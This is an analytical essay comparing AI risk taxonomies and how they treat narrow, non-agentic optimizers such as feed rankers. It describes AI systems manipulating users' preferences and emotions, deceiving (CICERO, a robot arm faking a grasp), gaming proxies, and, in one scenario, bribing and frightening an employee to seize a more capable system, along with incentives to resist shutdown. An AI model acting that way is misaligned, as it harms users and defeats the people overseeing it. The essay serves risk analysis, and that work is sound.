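# How three taxonomies of societal-scale AI risk treat narrow tools

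## Narrow optimizers and what a risk taxonomy is for

A taxonomy of AI risk sorts the ways AI could do harm into categories. Some taxonomies include every harm, down to one person's wrongly refused loan, while others deal with societal-scale harm, meaning harm to a whole society or its systems, or to very large numbers of individuals. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts societal-scale harms by who is accountable for the technology and what those people expected and intended. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by source: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates existential catastrophes (human extinction, or a decline from which humanity cannot recover) that happen in one abrupt event from those that build up through many smaller harms.

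Critch and Russell observe that most research on societal-scale AI risk has focused on a single advanced system whose aims go wrong. Much of the software that already affects millions of people is far narrower. It ranks posts, suggests a rent or proposes a molecule, and then people or other programs act on the result. Whether the three taxonomies have a place for the harm this software does depends on what exactly sets it apart.

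### Optimizer, narrow, non-agentic

An optimizer is a system that searches for outputs that score high on some measure. Suppose a car maker has a program that takes 1,000 candidate designs for a bracket, computes the stiffness per kilogram of each, and returns the design with the highest figure. An engineer then decides whether to build it. The program doesn't order the steel, or try again if the engineer rejects the design.

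Stiffness per kilogram is a measurable proxy for what the designers want, a good bracket. A proxy is much less reliable for picking the top design out of 1,000 than for rating a single design. Suppose the real quality of the designs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and each score is the real quality plus an independent error with the same spread. For a design picked at random, the error averages zero. The highest of the 1,000 scores will be about 4.6 units above the mean, and on average half of that, 2.3 units, is error. Number 412 is probably still a good bracket, but the search has favored designs whose scores are too high. If the error comes from something the score leaves out, such as corrosion, and the firm fits the bracket to ten million cars, then a program that can only sort a list has helped cause large-scale harm.

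*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, under which a system is an optimizer only if it runs a search itself, against an objective that it represents explicitly. A bottle cap holds water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, the process that trains an image classifier searches for settings that give few errors, while the finished network generally just turns a picture into a label. On this definition, a network that predicts clicks is probably not an optimizer on its own, but a program that uses it to score 1,000 posts and show the ten highest is a shallow optimizer.

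A narrow tool is an AI system for one kind of task, whose outputs people or other software act on. By contrast, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), describes general-purpose AI as systems that can do many different tasks, like writing, coding, translating or generating images. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews evidence on general-purpose systems, so the bracket program and similar tools fall outside its scope. A narrow tool can still be powerful. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of a model with powerful biological capabilities, which would be enough to help a malicious expert develop a new bioweapon.

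A non-agentic system does not choose and carry out plans in the world in pursuit of a goal of its own. This is the hardest of the three terms to pin down; *The AI Agent Index* (2025) concedes that there is no widely accepted definition of "AI agent". It works with four properties that also appear in Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, who treat agency as a matter of degree:

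- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if built to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead.

Chan and colleagues compare two ways of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system does all of this once it is given the topic. The bracket program scores high on goal-directedness, since its objective is a single number, and close to zero on directness and planning. So a system can be purely an optimizer and have almost no agency. A system can also be autonomous without being agentic. Many factory robots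 run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues don't consider them agentic because their actions affect only the product they are making.

Other lists differ in detail. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) names persistence, autonomy, goal-directedness and operation in open environments. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), proposes six abilities: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. The bracket program is not an agent on any of these accounts.

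### Where the boundary blurs

Unlike a bracket, people change when a program scores them. A system that acts on the same users every day and learns from their responses therefore alters its own future input, which makes it hard to tell whether it is an optimizer or an agent.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender judged on predicting clicks can improve either by predicting better or by changing who its users are and what they like, so that prediction gets easier. In their simplest experiment, a program predicts two random numbers, both centered on zero, so the best guess for each is zero if the program ignores a loophole. The loophole is that a guess above 0.5 for one number makes the other easier to predict at the next step. An ordinary learning algorithm did not exploit it. The researchers then added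 an outer loop that trained several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with altered copies of the best. With this loop, learners often exploited the loophole, although the measure of success had not changed.

In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop produced earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests. Both settings are toy models, and the researchers had built the drift into the simulated users. Still, the experiments show that selection over a long enough period is sufficient to produce a system that benefits from changing people, even if the system has no plan to do so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) make a related argument in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that training over a long horizon gives a recommender a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier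 to satisfy.

Commercial systems have since moved toward longer horizons. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) at the image-sharing platform Pinterest define the ideal objective as a sum, over time, of whether the user returns within a set window. Return visits are rare and come late, so the engineers reward earlier proxies, such as saves and long chains of clicks from one image to the next. They justify these proxies partly by showing that deeper actions go with longer sessions, and longer sessions with quicker returns. Users whose sessions lasted more than five minutes came back about 2.2 hours sooner at the median. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is observational. Online tests showed gains in engagement and retention, and the method now runs in Pinterest's home feed, related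 images, search and notifications.

The software still scores and sorts, but its score is now a prediction of what a person will do later, and no human checks each feed before it goes out. By the criteria Chan and colleagues list, it therefore acts more directly and over a longer horizon than the bracket program.

A field experiment on a short-video platform shows how much a narrow optimizer can look like an agent. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign that, between 1 and 5 a.m., boosted videos of celebrities telling users to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. In Luo and colleagues' explanation, which fits their data, the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have watched. The reminders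 happened to reveal this, and the next update to the recommender responded to it. From outside, the same result could look like a system defending its goal against interference.

A ranker like this is non-agentic as long as no part of it plans steps toward a future state of the user and then carries them out. It is a borderline case, though, and someone who gives the most weight to directness of impact could reasonably call it agentic.

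### Ngo's survey of risks without agents

Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* is an attempt to list what could go badly wrong for humanity even if AI systems never become autonomous agents with general capabilities. Ngo had seen few earlier explorations of the subject and warns that all of it is very speculative and mainly a way to get a feel for the subject.

The essay begins with inequality. Ngo expects automation to make most human skills much less valuable, but doubts that economic inequality alone would stop the kind of moral progress seen in the past, given a somewhat democratic rule of law. Ngo worries more that a small elite could keep power indefinitely because AI does the work of keeping control, and that the elite could be smaller as AI does more of this work.

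The next group of risks covers ways AI could make the world easier to damage. Persuasive systems could spread propaganda to whole populations or "hack" the minds of particular politicians. If one AI system runs all essential services, such as the electrical grid, a single bug could bring them down. AI could also make war between great powers more likely. The last group concerns digital minds (AI systems that can suffer, or computer emulations of humans), which people might exploit on an industrial scale. A further section restated Paul Christiano's argument about a "slow-rolling catastrophe" from AIs that pursue easily measured targets. Ngo later stopped fully endorsing that section, after Christiano said his argument was not about narrow, non-agentic systems.

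Ngo ends with four questions for thinking about the subject. The first two ask what would raise the chances of a worldwide totalitarian regime and of conflict between great powers. Another asks what would lead people to misuse AI more often or to do more damage when they do. The last asks how digital minds that matter morally might be open to harm.

The corroding bracket fits none of them, since it involves no tyrant, war, misuse or digital mind. Ngo considers a few everyday harms from tools that work roughly as intended, but sets them aside. Ngo writes that AI-driven addiction could become "a large public health problem, but not a catastrophic threat", and expects ordinary mechanisms to cope with failures in centralized services. This is largely because Ngo sets a higher threshold, asking about the long-term course of humanity, whereas a large public health problem easily counts as societal-scale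 harm in Critch and Russell's sense. The essay is useful as a list of extreme outcomes, but it gives little help in sorting the harms that narrow optimizers have already done.

### What a taxonomy should do

Critch and Russell hold that a taxonomy is useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. A category nobody had thought about can prompt people to look for cases of it, and putting a case in the right category should help identify the people or rules that need to change.

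A taxonomy is exhaustive if every case falls into at least one category, and exclusive if no case falls into more than one. For exhaustiveness, Critch and Russell borrow the "fault tree" from safety engineers. The engineer starts with the failure to avoid and splits it by some condition, such as whether a given part was working, then splits each branch again. As long as the branches at every split cover all the possibilities, the endpoints together cover every possible failure.

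Exhaustiveness is easy to achieve, however. Critch and Russell give the example of a taxonomy that sorts harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. It is both exhaustive and exclusive, but separating a disaster on the 6th from one on the 7th teaches nobody how to prevent either. Adding an "other" category to any list has much the same effect, making it exhaustive without making it more informative.

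Mutually exclusive categories matter most when counting cases, because overlaps inflate the totals. When choosing a remedy, overlap may be harmless, because a disaster with two causes can require two remedies. It becomes a problem when the categories imply different remedies and the taxonomy provides no way to choose between them.

These considerations give a placement test of three questions, which can be put to any case and any scheme:

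1. Does the definition of some category admit the case?
2. Does the definition of more than one category admit it?
3. Does the remedy attached to the category fit the cause of the harm?

Prime-number days pass on the first two questions and fail on the third, since no remedy comes with either box.

### Two earlier schemes

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, classifies AI systems by how they became dangerous, using a grid of eight cells. The four columns give the cause: on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, which means through the system's changes to itself. The two rows give the timing, before or after deployment. For example, a saboteur tampering with the code during development falls under "on purpose" before deployment, while a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a running machine falls under "environment" after deployment.

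The bracket program fits in the grid, because Yampolskiy counts badly weighted scoring functions among the mistakes made before deployment, and a score that omits corrosion is close enough to count as one. Yampolskiy admits that the categories overlap, with most types of problem fitting in several, and puts each type where it is most likely to occur. The third question barely applies, because the paper lists ways to go wrong and refers readers to an earlier survey for solutions.

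Tools appear in the grid mostly as systems that could become dangerous by turning into agents. Yampolskiy warns that even "Tool AI", which only answers questions in one domain, could become extremely dangerous if it tried to obtain more computing power at any cost. Critch and Russell object to the grid's assumption that a system's creators share a single intention. When systems from different makers interact, there may be no such intention to classify. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, still used the grid as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

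Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, begin with the common division of AI risks into misuse, where people use a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Governments can reduce misuse by restricting access to dangerous technology and punishing offenders, while engineers can reduce accidents by making systems more robust and easier to interpret. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that both labels identify only the last step in the chain of causes, and they add a third perspective, structure, for the incentives and pressures around the people involved. For example, according to one prominent account, Europe's railroads helped bring on the First World War because their interlocking schedules forced all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

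This lets a taxonomy include harm from a tool that works as intended. The corresponding remedies are regulation, liability rules and shared norms that change everyone's incentives together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

Their best example also shows how the categories overlap. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was therefore an accident with a structural cause. The bracket case would be another if the firm had skipped corrosion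 tests to beat a rival to market. A later essay, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, accepts that structural risk overlaps with both misuse and accident.

Negligence also fits poorly into the older pair of labels, "accident" and "misuse". In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter places negligent but unintended harm between the two. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that calling something an "accident" need not excuse anybody, since people use the word for the Boeing 737 MAX incidents and still blame Boeing. If so, someone may still be responsible for harm classified as an "accident", but the label does not identify who.

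## Critch and Russell's decision tree: sorting harm by who is accountable

Critch and Russell make responsibility the basis of their scheme. Their accountability tree starts from a case in which AI technology has caused societal-scale harm, and consists of up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology. The first "no" settles the type:

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
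2. Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected". Examples are a lab leak or a surprisingly addictive open-source product.
3. Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected". An example is a popular product that creates problems and then partly solves them, but only for its users.
4. Do they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, willful indifference. The creators want profit or influence and let pollution, mental illness or misinformation happen as a side effect.
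5. Are they state actors, working on behalf of a government body? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

Each question has a yes-or-no answer, so every case must end at one of the six types. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a guide for NASA, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) warn that the faults in an ordinary fault tree "are not exhaustive", because the analyst includes only those that seem realistic. The accountability tree is exhaustive purely because of how its questions are worded, so it would stay exhaustive even if Critch and Russell had overlooked most of the ways AI can do harm.

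A fault tree can also combine causes, showing for example that a tank ruptures only if a valve sticks and the operator misses the alarm. The accountability tree gives each case a single path, so it cannot show that a careless developer and a malicious user together caused a disaster.

Types 2 to 6 depend on what the creators expect or intend, so they apply only when the creators share some expectation or intention. Type 1 covers the cases where they don't. Critch and Russell call it a hedge against gaps in the other five types, and it includes the cases they found missing from Yampolskiy's grid. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which stock-trading algorithms from many companies interacted. But Type 1 covers only harm with many creators. If one company makes a tool and ten thousand firms use it badly, the tool still has a unified creator, so the decision tree moves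 on to the questions that separate Types 2 to 6.

When the paper came out, Critch hoped it would make the case for using "logically exhaustive arguments" to identify risks. But the paper's own prime-number example shows that an exhaustive taxonomy isn't necessarily useful. Whether the six types are useful still depends on the remedies they suggest.

### The email helper

In one of the paper's fictional stories, a tech giant with over a billion users adds a feature that drafts replies to email. Many users can't see the reasoning behind the drafts, so the company adds a private note that explains each one. When Julia invites a user to a party at 8:00, the feature suggests accepting but arriving at 9:00. Its note reminds the user about plans with Kevin until 8:30 and adds that there's no need to tell Julia, who might be jealous or offended.

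The helper gets positive feedback whenever the user sends the suggested message. It gets more when its notes make the user nervous, because it then seems to be guiding the user through a tricky situation. So it gradually learns to recommend more secrecy and to point out more ways of giving offense. A large fraction of the population becomes anxious about writing to other people and easier to offend, and it takes years for everyone to notice.

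This tool is narrow and does not plan to make anyone anxious, and a person presses "send" every time. But its learning process uses sent drafts as a proxy for good help, and has produced notes that get more drafts sent without helping.

The creators in the story are a single company, which rules out Type 1. Critch and Russell assume that the company expects a major impact, which is reasonable for a product with a billion users. It does not expect a substantial risk. Nobody designed the harmful behavior, and the creators later wish they had asked users a question like "how are you feeling about your email today?" The story therefore falls under Type 3, worse than expected, before the tree reaches its questions about intent and state involvement.

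The answer about impact is uncertain, because a product manager who adds a reply button to an email program might expect it to have no effect on society, and then the same harm would be Type 2. The two types have different remedies. For Type 2, Critch and Russell want systems that predict and limit their own impact and account for how many copies are running. If a bot sends one person to Central Park for lunch, that person has a relaxing walk, but a million copies of the bot would fill the park. For Type 3, they want developers to pay direct attention to whether people benefit, since people can use a product often without benefiting from it.

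The Type 3 remedy fits the email helper much better. The helper's notes are bad even for a single user, so a smaller release would reduce the number of victims without addressing the cause. Asking users how they feel would at least measure what the proxy leaves out.

Critch and Russell also suggest "assistance games", a way of designing software to be uncertain about what its user wants and to learn this from the user's behavior. They admit that the simplest assistance games don't deal with technology that changes what the user wants. This limitation is serious here because a user whom the helper has made anxious may sincerely want more warnings.

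### Narrow tools in the other stories

Six of the paper's seven stories are about narrow tools throughout. The one most similar to the email helper story is about a program that mediates between institutions. Governments of neighboring states use it to negotiate laws and treaties, and it learns strategies that increase engagement. It keeps settling small disputes, which pleases the staff involved, but the agreements become so complex that the governments can't handle foreign affairs without it. Trade slowly declines and wars become more frequent. This is also a Type 3 harm and involves the same mistake about the proxy, but the damage is to institutions.

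The purest optimizer is X-corp's automated testing system, which tries new settings to expand the company's user base. It learns that X-corp can grow by getting its users to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the strategy is profitable and the company never finds a convenient time to change it. One employee brings in an outside nonprofit to audit the system, but it is too opaque for the auditors to find conclusive evidence, and X-corp keeps growing.

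Critch and Russell use this story to illustrate Type 4, willful indifference. They propose regularly examining how companies affect their users, as is done with food and drug companies, and building AI systems whose decisions people can interpret, so that indifferent creators have fewer chances to ignore harm. Both remedies address the cause, since X-corp has a reason not to examine its effects and outsiders have no means of doing so.

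Two stories illustrate Type 2. In one, a social media company generates artificial hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks. People who want to incite hatred reuse the lines as "scientifically proven insults", so the harm spreads even if nobody runs the generator again. In the other, a chatbot gives advice about stress. Users like it in a six-month test, but the test doesn't recruit whole groups of friends. After the open-source version goes viral, more than half of people aged 20 to 30 use it regularly. Friends discover that it has advised them all to get some distance from whatever is stressing them, and whole groups leave their jobs or schools together.

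The arrest predictor is harder to classify. Scientists release an algorithm that uses public and purchasable data to answer questions about a person. Employers use it to screen out applicants who are likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past convicts then can't find work, and more of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the algorithm too, and it directs them toward the unemployed. News of the arrests reaches social media, where the algorithm picks it up and rates the same people as even riskier.

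Critch and Russell present this story as Type 1. But the scientists who developed the algorithm look like a unified group of creators, and if so, the case should fall under Type 2 or Type 3. Its use, however, is spread over thousands of employers and police departments. The question in the tree is about who created the technology, while the description of Type 1 also covers cases where nobody is uniquely accountable for its use. Critch and Russell also mention the story under Type 2, as an example of technology whose reach grows when people copy or modify it.

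For Type 1, they recommend regulators who can watch how algorithms from many companies interact, since individual companies may be unable to notice the pattern. That would help with the arrest predictor, but their suggestion that large spending on computing could trigger oversight would not. They cite a proposal with example thresholds of more than 1,000 AI chips or 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A program that scores job applicants could do all the damage in the story and stay far below both.

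The seventh story, the "production web", also begins with tools. Competing companies sell management assistants that analyze a firm's cash flows and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. One company develops a version that does engineering, including upgrades to the management assistants. Firms that insist on human workers fall behind. Eventually a group of fully automated companies in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing can operate without outside input, and they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need. By this stage the software is choosing plans and carrying them out, so it is no longer a narrow, non-agentic tool, whereas a person using the email helper is still pressing "send" when the damage is at its worst.

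Critch told several versions of the production web in an earlier essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Managers lose their jobs first in one version, and engineers in another. In a third, banks automate to keep up. The ending is always the same, because competitive pressure pushes the world toward it regardless of who takes which step. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" and recommends both giving each AI system strong preferences against human extinction and reducing the pressure to produce.

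The story may not require both. If each company's software faithfully served its owners, it presumably wouldn't let them run out of oxygen, so individual systems seem to have gone wrong in the ordinary way. But an owner who told the software to move fast enough to survive may get exactly what that instruction implied, and regret it.

### Why the tree needs no claim about agency

The tree's five questions are about the makers of a system and what they expected and intended, rather than about the machine, so a feed ranker gets the same type whether or not it counts as an agent. Critch and Russell say the tree is for harms from AI "or algorithms more broadly", which would include the bracket program. The car maker is a unified creator. If it expected the brackets to matter to society and saw no substantial risk, the harm is Type 3, and the Type 3 remedy would be to check the brackets for something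 the score doesn't measure, such as corrosion.

Critch and David Krueger had already taken this approach in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which defines an AI "system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. They call the term "agent-agnostic" and apply it to decision-making tools, agents and societies of machines.

This is an advantage for narrow tools, since nobody has to show that a ranker or a scoring program wants anything before classifying the harm. But someone who has placed a case in Type 3 still has to ask how agentic the system is before choosing a remedy. Under Type 3, Critch and Russell discuss deception, the creation of new problems that make users more dependent, and systems that have an incentive to stop people from turning them off. The email helper does create new problems, but the bracket program does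 none of these things, and a better off switch wouldn't have made the brackets safer.

### Creators, users and changing expectations

The tree works worst when the person who does the harm isn't the creator. One of its examples of Type 2 is the "unexpected repurposing of a research prototype". Yet Critch and Russell's discussion of Type 5, criminal weaponization, includes a program for piloting delivery drones that someone could repurpose to carry explosives. A delivery company might have written the program in good faith. If the company expected no major impact on society, the case is Type 2. If it expected a major impact but no substantial risk, the case is Type 3. Either way, the tree assigns a type before reaching the question of anyone's intent, so the case can't be Type 5.

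One possible fix is to treat anyone who alters a program as the creator of a new one. The criminals then count as the creators, and if they expect a major impact, the tree does classify the case as Type 5. The fix would also work for another of Critch and Russell's examples, a therapy program whose goal someone changes so that it inflicts psychological trauma. It fails when a criminal uses the tool without altering it.

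The repair also doesn't fit Critch and Russell's advice for Type 5, which is about releasing software that other people can't turn to harmful ends. Their example is a program that describes pictures, with a filter that makes it refuse any picture containing a person. A hacker could remove the filter and run the rest, so they advise developers to "obfuscate" the code, or scramble it so that it gives the same outputs but is hard to take apart. In 2023, the methods with a rigorous theoretical basis were still too inefficient to be practical. The advice appears under Type 5, but it is for well-meaning developers, whose own answers to the tree's questions would put the case in Type 2 or Type 3.

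The 2020 report contains an earlier tree, about AI that would make human survival impossible, with a category that comes closer. "Involuntary deployment" covers technology that hackers or soldiers take from its developers, and technology that becomes dangerous after release because of events the developers didn't intend. However, a case reaches this category only if the developers had already recognized the danger, so a tool they thought harmless would have stopped at an earlier question.

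Other taxonomies account for users from the start. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, distinguishes risks by the intentions of both the builder and the users, so it would describe the drone case as a well-meaning builder with a malicious user. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a separate category for misuse, which applies even when a system works as designed. *Astra* (2026) adds a stage for risks that arise in use and holds the end user responsible for intentional harm such as deepfakes. But when the design is at fault, *Astra* assigns responsibility to the AI system instead of its developers. Critch and Russell's tree is better on that point because it always traces harm back to people.

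A harm's type may not reflect intent, even when the creator and the user are the same person. A stalker might write a program to torment one victim, share it, and be surprised when it spreads to a million users. The stalker intended harm but didn't expect a major impact on society. The tree's question about impact comes before its question about intent, so this harm is Type 2, like that of the well-meaning chatbot.

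Expectations also change after release, and the tree doesn't specify when to assess them. The email helper is Type 3 at launch. If the company learns of the anxiety from an internal study two years later and carries on, the harm from then on looks like Type 4, although the software is the same. This may be a strength, since the company has become more culpable and regulators should treat it differently. It works less well for the stress chatbot, which people can download and run offline. Its creators may learn that it is emptying colleges and have no way to recall it. They would then expect a substantial risk, but "willful indifference" would be an unfair description. The 2020 tree avoids some of this confusion because it classifies harm by what the developers recognized before the technology was both in use and dangerous.

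It is similarly unclear whose expectations count. At X-corp, some employees saw the danger, but management preferred not to see it. A company can be unified enough to hold accountable even when its members disagree about the risks. Whether the harm is Type 3 or Type 4 then depends on whether a worried engineer's memo counts as the company's knowledge.

Finally, the tree applies only to societal-scale harm. Critch and Russell include harms to individuals when these are "sufficiently widespread", but they set no number. The first hundred people whom the arrest predictor keeps out of work are presumably below the threshold, so the tree has no type for them, even though the cause will be the same for the first million. Small harms can still qualify if they add up, as in Critch and Russell's example of lead in food. Nobody notices the amount in one meal, but the effects on mental health build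 up. An email note that makes one reader slightly more suspicious is the same kind of harm.

### Published criticism and a later tree

Few writers seem to have criticized the tree directly. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists the six types in a survey of similar schemes and finds that the choice of categories across this literature seems "fairly subjective". The doubtful answers for the email helper and the arrest predictor support this judgment.

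Chin's alternative describes each risk along seven dimensions, so there is no need to choose one type. The dimensions include intent, whether the risk comes from humans, AI or both, and whether the harm spills over to people outside the activity. Each value has its own remedies. The email helper could call for failure analysis because the harm is unintentional, and for an impact assessment because the distrust spreads to people who never used the feature. But intent is still a single entry, either intentional or unintentional, that covers both builder and user, so the re-purposed drone would still be hard to classify.

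Critch has since published a different tree with Tsimerman, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which classifies ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. They note that the 2023 taxonomy doesn't explicitly consider this outcome or use the number of people who cause a catastrophe as a variable. They first ask whether the deaths resulted from an intent to kill. If so, they ask whether states, institutions, individuals or AI had that intent. The categories can overlap, so they assign each scenario to the first one that fits.

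This removes the problem with users, because a terrorist who repurposes someone else's drones is an individual with an intent to kill, regardless of who wrote the program. But it also puts all unintentional deaths into one category. The 2023 tree separates a company that failed to foresee a harm from one that foresaw it and went ahead, and classifying most harm from narrow tools requires that distinction.

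The new tree also brings back the question of agency, because using it requires deciding whether an AI system can have an intent of its own. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, society restricts general-purpose AI but lets narrow systems, such as social media algorithms, act freely, because most people believe that narrow systems have no goals. But some of these systems have picked up a desire to survive while learning to imitate people. One of them, which makes entertaining posts, bribes and frightens an employee of an AI company into handing over a more general system. Classifying this scenario on the 2023 tree would still start with what the social media company expected when it released the software.

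## Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's four sources of catastrophic risk

Critch and Russell sort harm by who made the technology and what those people expected. Hendrycks and colleagues look instead for what sets a disaster going, because they want each category to suggest something people can do about it. They divide catastrophic AI risk into four sources, each with a label for the kind of cause:

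- Malicious use (intentional): people use AI to cause devastation on a large scale.
- AI race (environmental or structural): competition pushes countries or companies to deploy AI unsafely, or to hand over control to it, although this is in nobody's interest.
- Organizational risks (accidental): accidents arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations that develop them.
- Rogue AIs (internal): people fail to control a technology more intelligent than they are.

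"Catastrophic" is a higher bar than "societal-scale". It means devastating consequences for vast numbers of people and, at the extreme, an existential catastrophe.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Yampolskiy's grid for the labels but use its four causes somewhat differently. By "environment" they mean mainly competition, rather than events like stray cosmic rays. They discuss faulty measures of success mainly under rogue AIs, whereas Yampolskiy counts them as mistakes. This second difference matters a lot for narrow tools, because a faulty measure is one of the main ways such a tool can do harm.

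### Malice, competition and accidents

The hazards under malicious use are bioterrorism, the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents, mass persuasion, and the use of surveillance and censorship to hold power permanently. Some of these need only a narrow tool, such as a drug-design model that researchers used to design toxic molecules. In the paper's fictional story, a startup's bioengineering model leaks, and extremists who had tried for years to design a virus use the model to create one.

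The delivery drone, which was hard to classify with the accountability tree, fits easily into this category. If a criminal loads the drone with explosives, that is malicious use, regardless of who wrote the program or what they expected. The remedies mostly suit narrow tools too. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend tighter access to AI with biological capabilities, identity checks on customers, and software that detects unusual behavior. They also propose making developers of general-purpose AI legally liable for damage, but this wouldn't cover the maker of a drug-design program.

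The AI race category covers autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and automatic retaliation, as well as companies that cut corners or replace their workers to keep up with rivals. Military leaders might accept a 10% chance of human extinction if the alternative were a 99% chance of losing a war. The corporate examples include the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to design and manufacture in 25 months while it was losing market share to imports. The car's gas tank was near the rear bumper and could explode in a collision.

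In the same section, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition works like natural selection and favors "selfish" AI, meaning AI with traits that expand its influence at the expense of humans. A program that automates a task and leaves many people jobless counts as selfish even if it has no concept of a human, so this hazard doesn't depend on agency. Their remedies include safety regulation, documentation of training data, human oversight of important decisions, international coordination, and perhaps public control of general-purpose AI. They think that a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

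Organizational accidents can happen without competition or malice. In 1979, poor maintenance and a procedural failure at a Soviet military laboratory caused an anthrax leak that killed at least 66 people. In a much milder AI example, OpenAI researchers were training a model to write uplifting text when they accidentally reversed the sign of its reward during a code cleanup. Overnight, the model learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text instead.

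Hendrycks and colleagues adopt the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that accidents are "normal" in complex systems, and conclude that organizations should focus on keeping them from becoming catastrophes. They also note that serious flaws can take years to surface, as with lead, asbestos and thalidomide. They recommend outside "red teams" that look for hazards, staged releases, internal audits, several layers of defense, and a rule requiring companies to make a positive case for safety before training or deploying a system.

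The corroding bracket fits here quite well, since the car maker could have tested a few hundred brackets in salt water before fitting ten million of them to cars. It fits the definition less obviously, because leaving corrosion out of a score isn't complex.

### Tools, agents and the evidence for rogue AIs

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish tools from agents in their section on malicious use. People use tools, such as hammers, toasters and toothbrushes, to pursue their own goals. Agents, such as a system that trades shares for profit or steers a car across town, "autonomously take actions in the world in order to pursue open-ended goals". According to the paper, AI agents pose a unique risk because people could build ones with dangerous goals. Somebody tried this in 2023 with ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to "destroy humanity". It collected research on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets,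 but couldn't form long-term plans.

Feed rankers and the bracket program are hard to place in this division. Unlike a toaster, they search for outputs that score well, but they don't act on open-ended goals. The paper has no separate term for this kind of optimizer.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" defines rogue AIs as systems that pursue goals against human interests, and again describes the risk as unique to AI. It lists four ways this could happen. In proxy gaming, a system scores well on a proxy for what people want without delivering it. In goal drift, a system's goals change over time. In power-seeking, a system acquires money, computers or influence because they are useful for its goal. In deception, a system behaves well only while people are watching.

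Much of the evidence comes from people or from fairly simple AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call their discussion of goal drift the most speculative part of the paper, and support it with examples such as people who first want money for what it buys and later want it for its own sake. For power-seeking, they cite game-playing agents that learned to build shelters because this helped them win at hide-and-seek. For deception, they cite CICERO, a Meta program that misled its allies in the board game Diplomacy, and a robot arm that learned to hold its hand between a camera and a ball so that it seemed to have grasped the ball.

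These systems chose actions, so they are better evidence about agents than a ranker is. But each was built for one game or task, and none was more intelligent overall than a person. The robot arm is also weak evidence of deception in the ordinary sense, because its training rewarded whatever looked like a grasp on camera, and it learned a position that looked like one.

Another example is Tay, a Twitter bot that Microsoft released in 2016. Internet trolls taught it to write hateful tweets in less than 24 hours. Hendrycks and colleagues use Tay to show how hard AI is to control. The incident could equally be classed as malicious use by the trolls, or as an organizational failure because Microsoft tested the bot inadequately.

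### Proxy gaming and Goodhart's law

Proxy gaming is the part of the category closest to narrow tools. It happens among people too. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi offered a reward for every rat's tail, and residents began cutting off the tails and letting the rats go. The paper then gives three AI examples:

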